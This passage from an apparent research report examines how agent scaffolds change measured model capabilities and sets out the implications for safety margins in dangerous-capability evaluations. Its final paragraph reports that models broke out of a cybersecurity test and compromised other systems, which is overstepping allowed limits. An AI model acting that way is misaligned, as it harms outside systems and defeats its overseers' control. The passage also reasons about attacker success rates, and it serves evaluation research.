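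The forecast was fairly close for the best agents but more than 20 points too low for a simple scaffold. The comparison isn't exact, because the forecasters' idea of low elicitation may have been weaker than mini-SWE-agent. They also left out recent advances in the use of inference compute, so some of them thought the predictions were too conservative. The gap was probably smaller because developers had trained their models to plan, use tools and correct mistakes, so a simple loop now brought out abilities that once needed more support.

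The large estimates and the small measured gains mostly have different starting points. The estimates describe gains like GPT-4's rise from 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite, which started from a model that couldn't explore the code or run anything. The Qwen Code and Claude Code releases all started from a working agent. Gains over a working agent are more relevant to setting a safety margin on top of a competent test, but the WebArena and Terminal-Bench results are reasons not to set that margin at zero.

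### Rare successes on dangerous tasks

The controlled evidence comes from two studies of code repair, which used one model with Qwen Code and another with Claude Code. The scaffolds compared were at most a year apart. Neither study tested dangerous abilities, and both measured average success, which can hide the change that matters most to an attacker.

Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult attack once in 1,000 attempts, and a new scaffold raises this to once in 100. On a benchmark of such tasks, the average score would rise by less than one percentage point, and neither study could have detected it. But for an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would rise from about 10% to 63%.

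Project Naptime is the clearest sign that tailored work can matter in such a field. Its gain with GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows was far larger than any gain from a year of general product development in these studies, though much of it probably came from new tools. Nobody has published a similar history for a recent model that started with good tools and was later given better scaffolds for one dangerous task.

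A scaffold can also change whether a model attempts something harmful. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary experiments that OpenAI ran after its models broke out of a cybersecurity test and compromised other systems in July 2026. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack systems outside the assignment could be more than 100 times lower with a production scaffold and system prompt than in its research set-up. The figure applies only to one evaluation, and it measures behaviour, not ability. But a scaffold that leaves a coding score unchanged could still greatly affect how safely the same model acts.
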